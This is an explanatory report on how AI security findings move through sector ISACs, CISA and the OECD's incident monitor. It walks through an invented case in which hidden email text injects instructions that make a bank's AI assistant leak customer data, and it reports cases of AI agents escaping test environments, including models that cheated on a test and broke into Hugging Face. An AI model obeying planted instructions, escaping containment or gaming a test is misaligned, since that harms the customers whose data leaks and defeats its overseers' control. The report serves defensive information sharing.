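# How AI security findings are shared through sector ISACs and the OECD

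## What are ISACs, what does the OECD do on AI, and what is an AI security finding?

Organisations that run computer systems share many security risks because they buy the same products and face the same attackers. When one hospital discovers that a piece of software lets intruders in, every other hospital using that software is also at risk, and most will learn about the flaw only if somebody tells them. Many organisations also build artificial intelligence (AI) systems on models from the same few developers, so a trick that works against one company's chatbot may well work against another's.

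An AI security finding is information that others could use to protect themselves. It may describe a weakness in an AI system, an attack on one, an attack made with AI, or an act by an AI system that caused or nearly caused harm. Two established channels can carry such findings. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass confidential warnings among organisations in one sector, such as banks or hospitals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects public reports of AI incidents and AI developers' accounts of how they manage risk, mainly for governments' use. ISACs first dealt with ordinary cyber and physical threats, and the OECD's work on AI grew out of its work on economic policy.

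### Information sharing and analysis centres

An ISAC is a member organisation that collects security warnings from its sector, analyses them and passes them on. In *About ISACs*, the National Council of ISACs describes them as typically non-profit bodies that critical infrastructure owners and operators set up. Most can receive reports and send warnings around the clock.

ISACs originated in the United States. According to *The landscape of European ISACs in 2023* (Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska, 2024), the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995 led to a presidential commission on critical infrastructure, which proposed bodies through which companies and government could share information. President Bill Clinton took up the proposal on 22 May 1998 in *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (White House, 1998). He told officials to encourage infrastructure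 owners to create "a private sector information sharing and analysis center", in the singular, and left its design to the companies. The directive names the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a possible model. Under that model, the centre would have technical expertise but no regulatory or police role. It would keep baseline statistics and a library of past events, and act as a clearing house for information within and between sectors. Clinton preferred participation to be voluntary, and ordered studies of the liability that companies might incur by sharing information.

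Each sector got its own centre. The financial industry formed the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Nineteen companies announced the fourth, for the information technology industry, in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001).

Each centre decides whom to admit. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, full members must be regulated financial firms or financial trade associations. Security vendors can take part on separate terms, without access to the main sharing platform or the members' chat. Regulators and supervisors cannot access the channels, except for staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems. A bank can therefore tell its competitors about an attack without the same message going to its supervisor.

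Members also control how widely a warning is shared, using the four labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). In FS-ISAC's version, red information stays with its original recipients. Amber information may go to colleagues who need it and to service providers under a duty of confidentiality. Green information may go to peers and trusted partners but not to the public, and clear information, which FS-ISAC still calls white, may go to anyone. If the sender chooses no label, amber applies. FS-ISAC also leaves the sender's name off its alerts unless the sender agrees to be named.

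Some of the sharing is automated. A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as an internet address or file fingerprint, that a defender can search for or block. STIX is a standard format for describing cyber threats, including indicators. TAXII is a standard method for sending these descriptions between computers, so a member's security systems can import them without anyone retyping them.

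Membership usually costs money. Health-ISAC, whose members range from hospitals to drug companies, charges between $2,400 and $95,000 a year depending on revenue and gives all members the same benefits. FS-ISAC sets its dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, based on assets, revenue and similar measures. It offers different levels of service, and US banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the most critical warnings.

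The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, relied on federal subsidies for more than 20 years and charged its members nothing. The Department of Homeland Security then ended its support, and MS-ISAC began charging fees on 1 October 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that membership fell by roughly 70%, from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 in mid-June 2026. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their access as a result. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. The head of the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, maintains that the threat information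 is as good as before, although fewer sensors and other devices now supply it. The places that left are more clearly worse off, and many of them could not afford the fee.

#### The national council, CISA and centres abroad

In the United States, the ISACs coordinate through the National Council of ISACs, which dates from 2003 and has 28 member organisations. Their operations centres hold daily and weekly calls, exchange daily reports and requests for information, and train together in exercises. According to the council's *About NCI*, it invites organisations that a sector's leaders have designated as their official forum for sharing threat information. The council's *Member ISACs* includes centres for water utilities, schools, space companies, food producers and tribal governments, but none for AI. The AI-ISAC that the US government proposed in July 2025 would fill that gap.

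The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main federal partner of the ISACs but generally does not run them. The Communications ISAC is a partial exception because it is a joint industry-government partnership. CISA coordinates the federal effort to protect critical infrastructure and runs its own free service for exchanging threat indicators. It also pays for commercial threat intelligence that selected ISACs receive free, according to CISA's *Information Sharing*. FS-ISAC keeps two liaison staff at CISA and shares members' information with government partners only with the originator's explicit permission.

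Companies can get threat warnings from federal agencies as well as from ISACs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) share threat information with all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, while 12 other agencies each serve their own sectors, as HSToday reported. These warnings can be slow. One nonfederal partner told GAO that the FBI briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. The National Council of ISACs says many of its members move faster than government. The council has an interest in saying so, but GAO's example gives the claim some support.

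European centres are more loosely organised and closer to the state. Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska found 15 established ISACs with members in more than one country and surveyed ten of them in 2023. Five of the ten were informal associations. Membership ranged from nine to 809, and most had between 20 and 50 members. Four had state administrative bodies as members, and six had state-owned companies. Six charged compulsory fees, while others relied on voluntary fees, sponsorship or donated work. Europe has no public register like the American council's list, so the centres are hard to count. European Union law does not require ISACs, but Article 29 of the NIS 2 Directive, the main EU cybersecurity law, obliges member states to let companies exchange threat information voluntarily. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises new centres and brings existing ones together at a regular summit,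 according to its *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)*.

Japan's first ISAC, for telecommunications, dates from 2002. By 2020 the country also had ISACs for finance, electricity, cars, transport, software and trading houses, the largest of which had several hundred member companies, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's overview of cybersecurity information sharing, *サイバーセキュリティに関する情報提供枠組みについて*. ISACs in different countries also make agreements with each other. The American IT-ISAC signed one with its Japanese counterpart in November 2019, which its director described in Algeier (2019), *IT-ISAC Formalizes Operational Partnership with ICT-ISAC Japan*. Some American ISACs have become international, such as FS-ISAC, which has members in more than 70 countries.

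### The OECD and its work on AI

The OECD has 38 member states, including most of the richest economies, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic missions*. Its predecessor administered American and Canadian aid to Europe after the Second World War. Today it works on areas including tax, education and the digital economy, mainly by gathering evidence and agreeing on standards that governments then apply at home.

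The OECD began work on AI in 2016 with a forum on the technology's future. In 2018 it convened more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities to prepare a set of principles. In May 2019 its member governments adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which they revised in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation had 47 adherents by May 2024, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

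The OECD cannot compel companies to do any of this. In the Recommendation, it "recommends" that governments promote the principles and "calls on" AI actors, meaning those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems, to put them into practice. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment and are expected to try to carry it out, but most OECD instruments are not binding even on them, as JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains. Any duty to report has to come from national or EU law.

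The OECD's AI principles have included security from the start. AI systems should work safely under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision strengthened the passage on safety, so that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. To turn such principles into policy, governments need to know how AI systems fail in practice, so the OECD began working on incidents. It set out to agree on common definitions and a common way of reporting, as *AI Incidents* describes. In 2023 it also began the first phase of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public database built mainly from news reports. It started with the press because many incidents become public only that way, and it accepts that the events it can find are probably a small part of the total.

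The OECD became linked to AI developers through the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The OECD's AI principles informed the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD now runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which developers say how they apply that code. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the first submissions under the framework's second version.

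### Five kinds of AI security finding

ISACs grew up around attacks on computers, while the OECD's interest is in harm from AI whatever its cause. Between them they touch five kinds of finding, which call for different responses:

- A weakness in a model or AI product: a bank finds that its customer chatbot reveals other people's balances when a question is worded in a certain way.
- An attack on an AI system: someone hides an instruction in an invoice, and the AI assistant that processes the invoice follows it and sends out confidential files.
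- An AI-enabled attack: a criminal uses an AI copy of a finance director's voice to order a transfer.
- Harmful behaviour by an AI agent without an attacker: an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks out of the closed environment in which its developer is testing it.
- A near miss: an engineer sees that an agent is about to delete a hospital's patient records and stops it in time.

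The categories can overlap, since a near miss may begin with an attack or with a plain malfunction. Nor is the fourth kind hypothetical. Recent cases of agents escaping their test environments have sharpened the debate about AI risk, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*

Existing security practice handles AI-enabled attacks fairly well. A faked call still comes from a phone number and the money still goes to an account, so other banks can watch for both. A weakness in an AI product resembles one in any other software, at least where the vendor can fix it and send customers a patch. An attack on an AI system is harder to handle, because the attacker can endlessly reword a hidden instruction, leaving no fixed signature to look for. Defenders can still describe the method using the shared vocabulary of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques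 for attacking AI systems, each with its own code.

When an agent causes harm unprompted, defenders have much less to act on. The internet address in the logs may be the company's own, and the password may be one the company gave the agent, so there may be no hostile address to block. There may be no patch either. The behaviour can arise from the combination of the model's training, its instructions and its tools, and a second company that uses the same model with other tools may never see it. Other users would need an account of the task, the agent's permissions, what it did and what stopped it. FS-ISAC's list of things to submit mostly covers suspicious network activity, intrusions, unpublished vulnerabilities and detection rules. Its software extracts the indicators from each submission and checks them against other sources, and its automated feed carries indicators and vulnerabilities.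 Members may also submit lessons learned from incidents or raise almost any subject in the chat, so they could share an account of a misbehaving agent, but it would have to be prose for people to read.

Whether a near miss is shared may depend on whether there was an attacker. ISACs already handle failed attacks. Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska count attempted attacks among the incidents that members share, and a phishing message that fooled nobody still contains an address to block. When an AI agent nearly deletes a database by mistake, there is no intruder and no damage, so the staff who stopped it may not think of it as a security matter. The OECD is also likely to miss such a case, because its monitor starts from press reports, which seldom cover an event that a company averted in private.

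The two channels differ in most other respects as well.

| | Sector ISACs | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Member organisations, with additions from government agencies and other partners | News media, whose reports feed AIM; AI developers that answer the Hiroshima questionnaire |
| Audience | Members of one sector, and partners where the label allows | Governments first, but also researchers and the public |
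| Speed | Immediate alerts in a crisis, regular reports otherwise | AIM follows the news; developers' reports describe their general practice |
| Confidentiality | TLP labels limit onward sharing; alerts normally omit the contributor's name | Public |
| Purpose | To help members stop an attack or repair a weakness | To give policymakers evidence and make developers' practices comparable |

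## How does a finding about AI reach an ISAC's members?

ISACs handle findings about AI much as they handle other security warnings. A member submits what it knows, and the ISAC checks it and then warns the other members. The hardest part with AI is describing an attack in a form that other members' computers can use.

Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and drafts replies. An attacker sends the bank an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. Staff who open the email see nothing odd, but the assistant processes the hidden text along with the rest. It follows the instructions, collecting other customers' names and balances and sending them to an outside web address. A security analyst at the bank notices the unusual traffic and cuts off the assistant's internet access.

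Security specialists call this method indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in material the AI system will read and does not type them into the system. Other banks may have assistants with the same weakness. The invented bank belongs to FS-ISAC, which publishes much of its procedure.

### Submitting and checking the finding

The bank can enter the finding on FS-ISAC's alert platform, send it directly to the centre's analysts or post it to a members' email list. Submission is voluntary and open to every member, whatever level of service it pays for. The finding qualifies because the attack happened at the bank itself. Attacks on other financial firms, suppliers or infrastructure the sector relies on also qualify.

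FS-ISAC does not count publicly available information as a submission unless the member can link it to an event at its own firm. Other public information goes to the members' chat. This rule could keep some AI findings out of the alerts, since many attacks on AI systems first appear in published research. For example, a bank that had only read about emails containing hidden instructions for AI systems would raise the subject in the chat.

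The bank should remove its customers' data before it submits anything. The assistant's logs contain the names and balances that went to the attacker, and other banks can recognise the attack without them. The alert would normally omit the bank's name, but the evidence can still reveal which bank it was. If the hidden text addresses the assistant by its brand name, for example, any reader can tell whose assistant it was. Somebody has to find and remove such clues.

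FS-ISAC's software confirms who sent the submission, extracts the indicators, gives each indicator a confidence score, and publishes an automated alert to members, according to FS-ISAC's *FAQs*. No analyst has reviewed this alert, and its title and text identify it as automated. Analysts can use the same data to write a fuller alert that explains the threat.

In the bank's case, the software would probably pick out the sender's email address and the web address that received the data. Members could easily mistake an automated alert based on those two addresses for a warning about ordinary phishing. The analyst's version matters more here because the analyst can explain that the target was an AI assistant and that no employee had to click on anything.

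### Labelling and sending the warning

The bank chooses the label. Under amber, the default, a second bank could ask its AI supplier whether its own assistant has the same weakness, but it could not tell a hospital that uses the same product. The first bank would have to choose green to allow that. While the supplier is still working on a fix, the first bank might prefer red, with a short list of recipients, because the details would help other attackers.

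FS-ISAC sends alerts to groups based on region, level of service or shared interests, and users can filter them by subject and label. Each member gets a set number of user licences for the alert platform, so the engineers who run a bank's AI assistant, and are best placed to fix it, may not have one. They can still use the chat, which is open to everyone at a member firm, so a warning posted there may reach them.

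FS-ISAC also explains threats on phone and video calls. It holds regional calls twice a month and extra calls on single threats. In 2025 it added Rapid Response Calls, held within hours of an incident's announcement, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). On these calls, members hear from people with first-hand information and get immediate advice on limiting the damage.

For a major incident, FS-ISAC opens an amber chat channel to all members and may add a private red channel for the firms directly affected, according to its *Incident Response*. If the same hidden text had fooled AI assistants at several banks, those banks could compare their settings in the red channel while other members got the addresses to block in the amber one.

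Members may describe the weakness in the assistant, but they may not use FS-ISAC to organise a boycott of the company that supplies it. Under FS-ISAC's competition rules, each member decides for itself what to buy. The rules also forbid members to discuss prices, sales terms or business plans, either their own or a supplier's.

### What a machine-readable warning leaves out

Members can subscribe to FS-ISAC's automated feed in STIX format over TAXII, or through MISP, an open-source system for exchanging threat information. The STIX version comes in high-, medium- and low-confidence collections, according to ThreatConnect's *FS-ISAC Integration Installation and Configuration Guide*. A bank could block high-confidence addresses automatically and have staff check the others before blocking them.

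STIX suits some parts of the bank's finding better than others. Version 2.1, which FS-ISAC's platform supports, has standard entries for emails, web addresses and methods of attack, but not for AI models or prompts. Users can add their own extensions to cover these.

| What the bank knows | How STIX 2.1 can express it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The addresses that sent the email and received the data | Indicators that software can search for or block | Little, until the attacker changes addresses |
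| The hidden text | Text in the body of an email record | Protection against other wordings, since an exact match finds only copies |
| The method | An "attack pattern" entry with the MITRE ATLAS code for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 | How the method worked against this particular assistant |
| The assistant's access to accounts and the internet | A written note | Automatic use, since a person has to read the note |
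| The bank's remedy | A "course of action" entry with a written description | Automatic use, since each bank has to adapt the remedy to its own system |

Security specialists already distinguish indicators from the attacker's methods, and the UK government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* lists the two separately. Indicators alone can help defenders stop much ordinary phishing, because the attacker needs a web address or a file that they can block. A hidden instruction has no fixed wording that they could block in the same way.

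The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) catalogues attacks on AI by listing 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 narrower variants. It leaves out the exact instructions and tools that attackers use, because these are too numerous and change too quickly. An ISAC that tried to keep a complete list of malicious prompts would face the same difficulty.

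FS-ISAC fills the feed with indicators from members and vulnerabilities from an outside source. The addresses in the bank's report could therefore enter the feed, but the weakness in its assistant would not enter through that report. A bank that relied on the feed alone would be protected against this attacker only while the attacker kept using the same addresses.

Other banks need the written alert to close the weakness. They could send their own assistants an email containing a harmless hidden instruction and see whether the assistant follows it. They could also limit what the assistant can do. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* recommends that other software, rather than the AI model, check permissions and carry out approved actions. The model should hold no credentials, and a person should approve consequential actions such as sending information outside. Hidden text might still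 mislead a model set up this way, but the model could not send the data out on its own. This protection does not depend on the wording of the attack, so it is more useful to other banks than a copy of the prompt.

### Passing the warning to other sectors and to government

Many hospitals, councils and shops have AI assistants too. FS-ISAC can exchange warnings with their ISACs, including through the National Council of ISACs, but it could share the bank's warning outside the financial sector only if the bank chose a wider label than amber or gave permission.

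Each ISAC also sets conditions for passing on its warnings. REN-ISAC (2023), which serves universities and research bodies, requires recipients to remove its name and its members' names unless it indicates otherwise. A member that supplies information can add further limits, such as the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. The warning might therefore reach a hospital with a description of the attack but no sign of which bank or ISAC it came from. This protects the bank but makes it harder for the hospital to ask follow-up questions.

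An ISAC can pass AI material from another sector to its members. Health-ISAC's public alert *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025), dated 9 September, offered its members seven FS-ISAC papers. Their subjects included attacks on AI systems, the risks of buying AI from vendors, and rules for staff who use AI tools. FS-ISAC had already released the papers and Health-ISAC labelled its alert white, so sharing them did not require a bank's permission. The alert gave advice and did not report a new attack or weakness.

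FS-ISAC has two liaisons at CISA, two with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and an agreement to pass on cybercrime updates from Europol, the EU police agency. The liaisons anonymise members' information when necessary. FS-ISAC needs the bank's permission before it tells any government about the finding, so the bank could warn other banks and still keep the finding from CISA.

#### CISA's AI playbook

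The bank could also report the attack to CISA directly. In January 2025 the agency published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. About 150 specialists helped shape the playbook in two exercises. It is for organisations that develop, supply or use AI, so it covers both the bank and the company that built the assistant.

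In the playbook, CISA asks its partners to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. In the bank's case, the incident is the theft of data and the vulnerability is the weakness that allowed it. The playbook also explains how to send the information, what protections apply to it and what CISA may do after receiving it. CISA urges partners to build the playbook into their incident response plans. If the bank did so, it would not have to work out during an attack whom to tell and what to send.

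In September 2025, CISA's website still offered the playbook with no notice of withdrawal. The playbook creates no legal duty, so its usefulness depends mainly on whether CISA keeps it current and has staff to act on reports. CISA called it a living document and promised regular updates. These will be necessary because the AI systems that companies use have changed a great deal since January 2025, and many can now carry out long tasks with little supervision.

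### What individual ISACs do on AI

ISACs publish a lot of advice on AI, but they share findings mostly in private. They never post warnings marked amber or red on their public websites, so outsiders cannot count how many concern AI. The public material shows which centres have working groups on AI and what they recommend. A few centres also say that their members exchange findings.

#### FS-ISAC

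FS-ISAC had more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries in 2025. Its AI Risk Working Group brings together AI and security experts from those firms. The group has written for technical staff and executives about subjects such as deepfakes, data governance and the safe use of generative AI. On 24 March 2025, FS-ISAC (2025) released the group's *Charting the Course of AI*, which helps firms anticipate problems at each stage of introducing AI.

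FS-ISAC's warnings became more urgent in 2026, after AI developers announced models that could find software flaws and combine them into working attacks. FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), published on 19 April, warned that traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities no longer worked. The later update tells firms to assume that attackers are already exploiting a flaw and aim to fix it within hours or days. It also suggests waiting before adopting new open-source software or AI models, to allow time to find problems in them.

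Most of this is guidance, but FS-ISAC also asks members to share intelligence on AI-enabled attack techniques, on what models can do and on how far attackers have adopted them. It encourages members to work with suppliers on fixes, and to test them, before anyone discloses a vulnerability. The update also draws on lessons from member firms that had access to the most advanced models, so at least some of what members learn about AI reaches FS-ISAC and comes back to the sector as advice.

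#### Health-ISAC

Health-ISAC had over 1,000 member organisations in more than 140 countries in October 2025 (Health-ISAC, 2025). Members can join its AI Working Group. Health-ISAC published *Policies and Safeguards for the Safe Use of AI* on 28 April 2026 and *Frontier AI in the Health Sector* on 14 July.

The July paper, on hospitals' dependence on their suppliers' AI, advises them to look beyond conventional security checks and require vendors to be open about their AI models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*. That would help a hospital in the same position as the invented bank, because a hospital that does not know which model is inside a product cannot easily tell whether a warning about that model applies to it.

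#### IT-ISAC and MS-ISAC

IT-ISAC makes the most direct claim that members exchange information about AI threats. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, written after the US government proposed an AI-ISAC in July 2025, it says it frequently shares such intelligence with members. It has dedicated forums for this, and AI threats often come up in its Technical Committee and special interest groups. It also describes strong sharing between ISACs through the National Council. But IT-ISAC gives no examples or numbers, and it was arguing that the government did not need to create a new centre. Its account is good evidence that the forums exist, but weaker evidence of how much useful information passes through them.

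MS-ISAC can draw on AI guidance from its parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026) includes advice on applying its standard security controls to AI systems and agents. The advice covers prompt injection, data poisoning (where an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from) and unintended autonomous behaviour, which can cause harm without an attacker. The same issue discusses how advanced AI models speed up the discovery of software flaws, and what defenders should do before attackers benefit.

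#### Centres outside the United States

Australia's CI-ISAC serves several sectors, so a bank's finding could reach a hospital without passing between centres. Under the operating rules that CI-ISAC (2026) issued in January, members that work together on a security problem should share the lessons for the benefit of all members. No participant may use what it learns through the centre to gain a competitive advantage over another. A rival bank could use the finding to protect its own AI assistant, but not to win over the first bank's customers.

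In Europe, financial institutions and central banks exchange threat information through a community called CIISI-EU. According to the ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook*, each member has its own MISP system connected to a central one provided by a computer security centre in Luxembourg. The platform can store indicators and find links between them. If two banks reported emails that sent data to the same web address, the platform could connect the cases even if the hidden texts were different. Participating central banks must separate their security staff from their bank supervisors, much as FS-ISAC keeps supervisors out of its channels.

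These arrangements were built for cyber threats in general, and an attack on an AI assistant fits within them.

### How ISACs use AI themselves

ISACs are also testing whether AI can help them handle warnings faster. At a conference panel in March 2026, Denise Anderson, the head of Health-ISAC, said the centre was looking into whether AI could speed up its alerts and help gather public information for its daily reports. Anderson also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a working group where centres from different sectors could compare their experience with AI (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

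Pam Lindemoen of RH-ISAC, which serves retailers and hospitality companies, was the most sceptical speaker. Lindemoen feared that faster sharing would produce more noise and that members would lose trust in their ISACs if quality fell. Lindemoen also worried about the "chain of custody", a reliable record of where information came from and who has handled it. If an AI model rewrites a report, members may not be able to tell which details came from the original. Lindemoen had not seen a product on the market that people trusted with this work.

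If an AI model copies one character of a web address wrongly, members could block a harmless site and leave the attacker's site open. FS-ISAC has warned against "blind acceptance of AI outputs", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, and experts recommend that a person check the results before anyone acts on them. These checks take up some of the time that automation saves. FS-ISAC's automated alerts offer a possible compromise, because members get them quickly but can see that no analyst has reviewed them. An ISAC could mark alerts written by AI in the same way.

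Sharing a finding about prompt injection carries a further risk, because the bank's submission would contain the hidden text. An AI model that an ISAC used to summarise submissions might follow the instructions in that text, just as the bank's assistant did. If the model could also read other members' confidential reports and send messages, an attack that began with one bank's customers could expose reports from the whole membership. An ISAC that uses AI to summarise submissions would need to restrict the model's access, or have a person remove malicious prompts before submissions reach the model.

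## How does the OECD collect and publish reports of AI incidents?

The bank's warning about hidden instructions would stay within FS-ISAC and not reach the OECD. The OECD's monitor, AIM, draws on published news, and companies cannot yet submit reports to it. The OECD has designed a standard form for such reports, the common reporting framework, but is still building the system to receive them.

### Incidents, hazards and unexploited weaknesses

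The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

The OECD counts four kinds of harm: damage to people's physical or mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes a company's financial losses and damage to its reputation, so a successful attack on its AI system will usually qualify.

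Incidents and hazards are serious if the harm is serious, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The most serious category is an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Each jurisdiction can decide what counts as serious and which incidents and hazards to address.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
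| AI hazard | An AI system could plausibly cause harm | A tester finds that the assistant obeys hidden instructions, before any attacker does |
| AI incident | An AI system has contributed to harm | An attacker uses the weakness to obtain customers' balances |
| Serious AI hazard | An AI system could plausibly cause serious harm | A tester finds that hidden instructions could make the assistant destroy account records that the bank cannot restore |
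| Serious AI incident | An AI system has contributed to serious harm | An attacker destroys those records |

The definition of a hazard covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, so a security weakness that nobody has exploited is a hazard. Perset and Aranda explain that a hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating conditions. They also classify near misses as hazards.

The definition sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be, and the category has become very broad in practice. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applied the label "hazard" to a report of security gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Tesla's plan for self-driving cars worldwide by 2027, and an investor's warning about human extinction. A security team looking for weaknesses to fix would have to separate them from speeches and product announcements.

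The labels are also inconsistent for near misses. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. AIM labelled the case an incident, even though the harm was "narrowly averted" according to its own explanation. Under Perset and Aranda's rule, it should probably have been labelled a hazard.

### How AIM turns news into entries

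The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process, which has worked as follows since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". It passes on events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. Two of OpenAI's language models sort the events, using a summary of each. GPT-4o mini removes those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
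3. The models then classify each article from its own text. The most common answer decides the event's label, so an event first classed as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds labels such as the type of harm, the country and who was affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
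5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning to the new one. If o3-mini judges that the event belongs with one of them, the software groups them. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

The software runs daily and adds articles to an entry for four days after the event. The OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to record later articles as separate events. The software writes the summary when it creates the entry, often before investigators have established what happened.

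The method does not include human review of entries before publication. The OECD does not verify the underlying news reports, and it warns that entries may contain errors and do not represent its official views. AIM's summaries carry a notice that they are machine-generated, as do FS-ISAC's automated alerts.

In early December 2026 the OECD was still developing a way to accept open submissions, and AIM was still labelled a beta version. The OECD also plans to include court rulings and decisions by regulators. These could add cases that the press missed, though usually long after the event.

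AIM had about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026, according to the OECD, and about 19,660 in early December, so it grew by roughly 30 entries a day. The OECD gives two different averages in its description of the method, 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day, and the recent growth fits the higher one.

The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, so comparisons over time need care. The earlier method used older machine-learning techniques. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes one that scored how positive or negative an article's first five sentences were. The OECD is reclassifying the older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, some of the change between 2024 and 2025 may come from the switch in methods.

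### A cyberattack in AIM

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and stole data from several. Anthropic announced the attack on 13 November, and the OECD's AIM entry, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), has the same date.

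The entry collects articles published on 13 and 14 November by outlets including the BBC, El País and The Register, along with Anthropic's announcement. The software labelled the event an incident because the articles described actual thefts of data. It classified the harm as economic or property harm and the affected groups as business and government. It also listed four industries, including finance and energy.

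Other steps worked less well. The software gave the AI system's task as "content generation", although Claude had scanned networks, written attack code and extracted data. The OECD's list of tasks includes "goal-driven organisation", which suits an agent better, and the software has since used that label for agents that escaped from tests. The entry also includes three articles, published the same day, about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude. The software classified these as describing no harm and labelled them "complementary information", but left them in the entry. That category does not appear in the OECD's published method, so the method may be out of date.

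A bank's security team could learn from this entry that such attacks happen and that finance was a target. To defend itself, the team would also need to know how the hackers got past Claude's safeguards and which tools they used, and it would have to follow the link to Anthropic's announcement to find out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds the same limitation in public incident databases, which mostly hold enough information to identify trends but too little to explain what caused an incident.

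The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers the same attack. In its *Incident 1263*, a named editor explains that Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and that the November date is when it published its findings. The record links to Anthropic's full technical report and to 34 news reports and other documents, some of which question how much of the attack Claude carried out on its own. These details help readers better judge the claims. The database also uses some automatic labelling, which filed this hacking campaign under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale".

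#### One break-in, five entries

AIM has more trouble with a story that develops over several weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OECD's software created at least five entries for this break-in:

- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (21 July 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and that no customer data was stolen.
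- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (25 July) dates the attack to 11–13 July and adds that OpenAI did not notice for days.
- *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (26 July) wrongly dates the attack to 22 July.
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (28 July) mentions four other platforms and the removal of data.
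- *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (28 July) names one of the other victims, a customer of the computing company Modal Labs.

The four-day limit probably explains some of the duplication, but it cannot explain all of it, because two entries have the same date and the software is supposed to compare every new event with existing ones. A person who finds only one entry gets only part of the information, and a researcher who counts entries would count the break-in five times.

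The AI Incident Database lists the break-in as one incident with a timeline. The timeline includes Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's admission on 21 July and a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published on 25 September. Defenders would probably learn most from the reconstruction, which came two months after AIM's entries.

### The common reporting framework

First-hand reports could supply details that news articles leave out. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident or hazard. The authors started with 88 criteria from four sources: AIM, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems and the OECD's product recall portal. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

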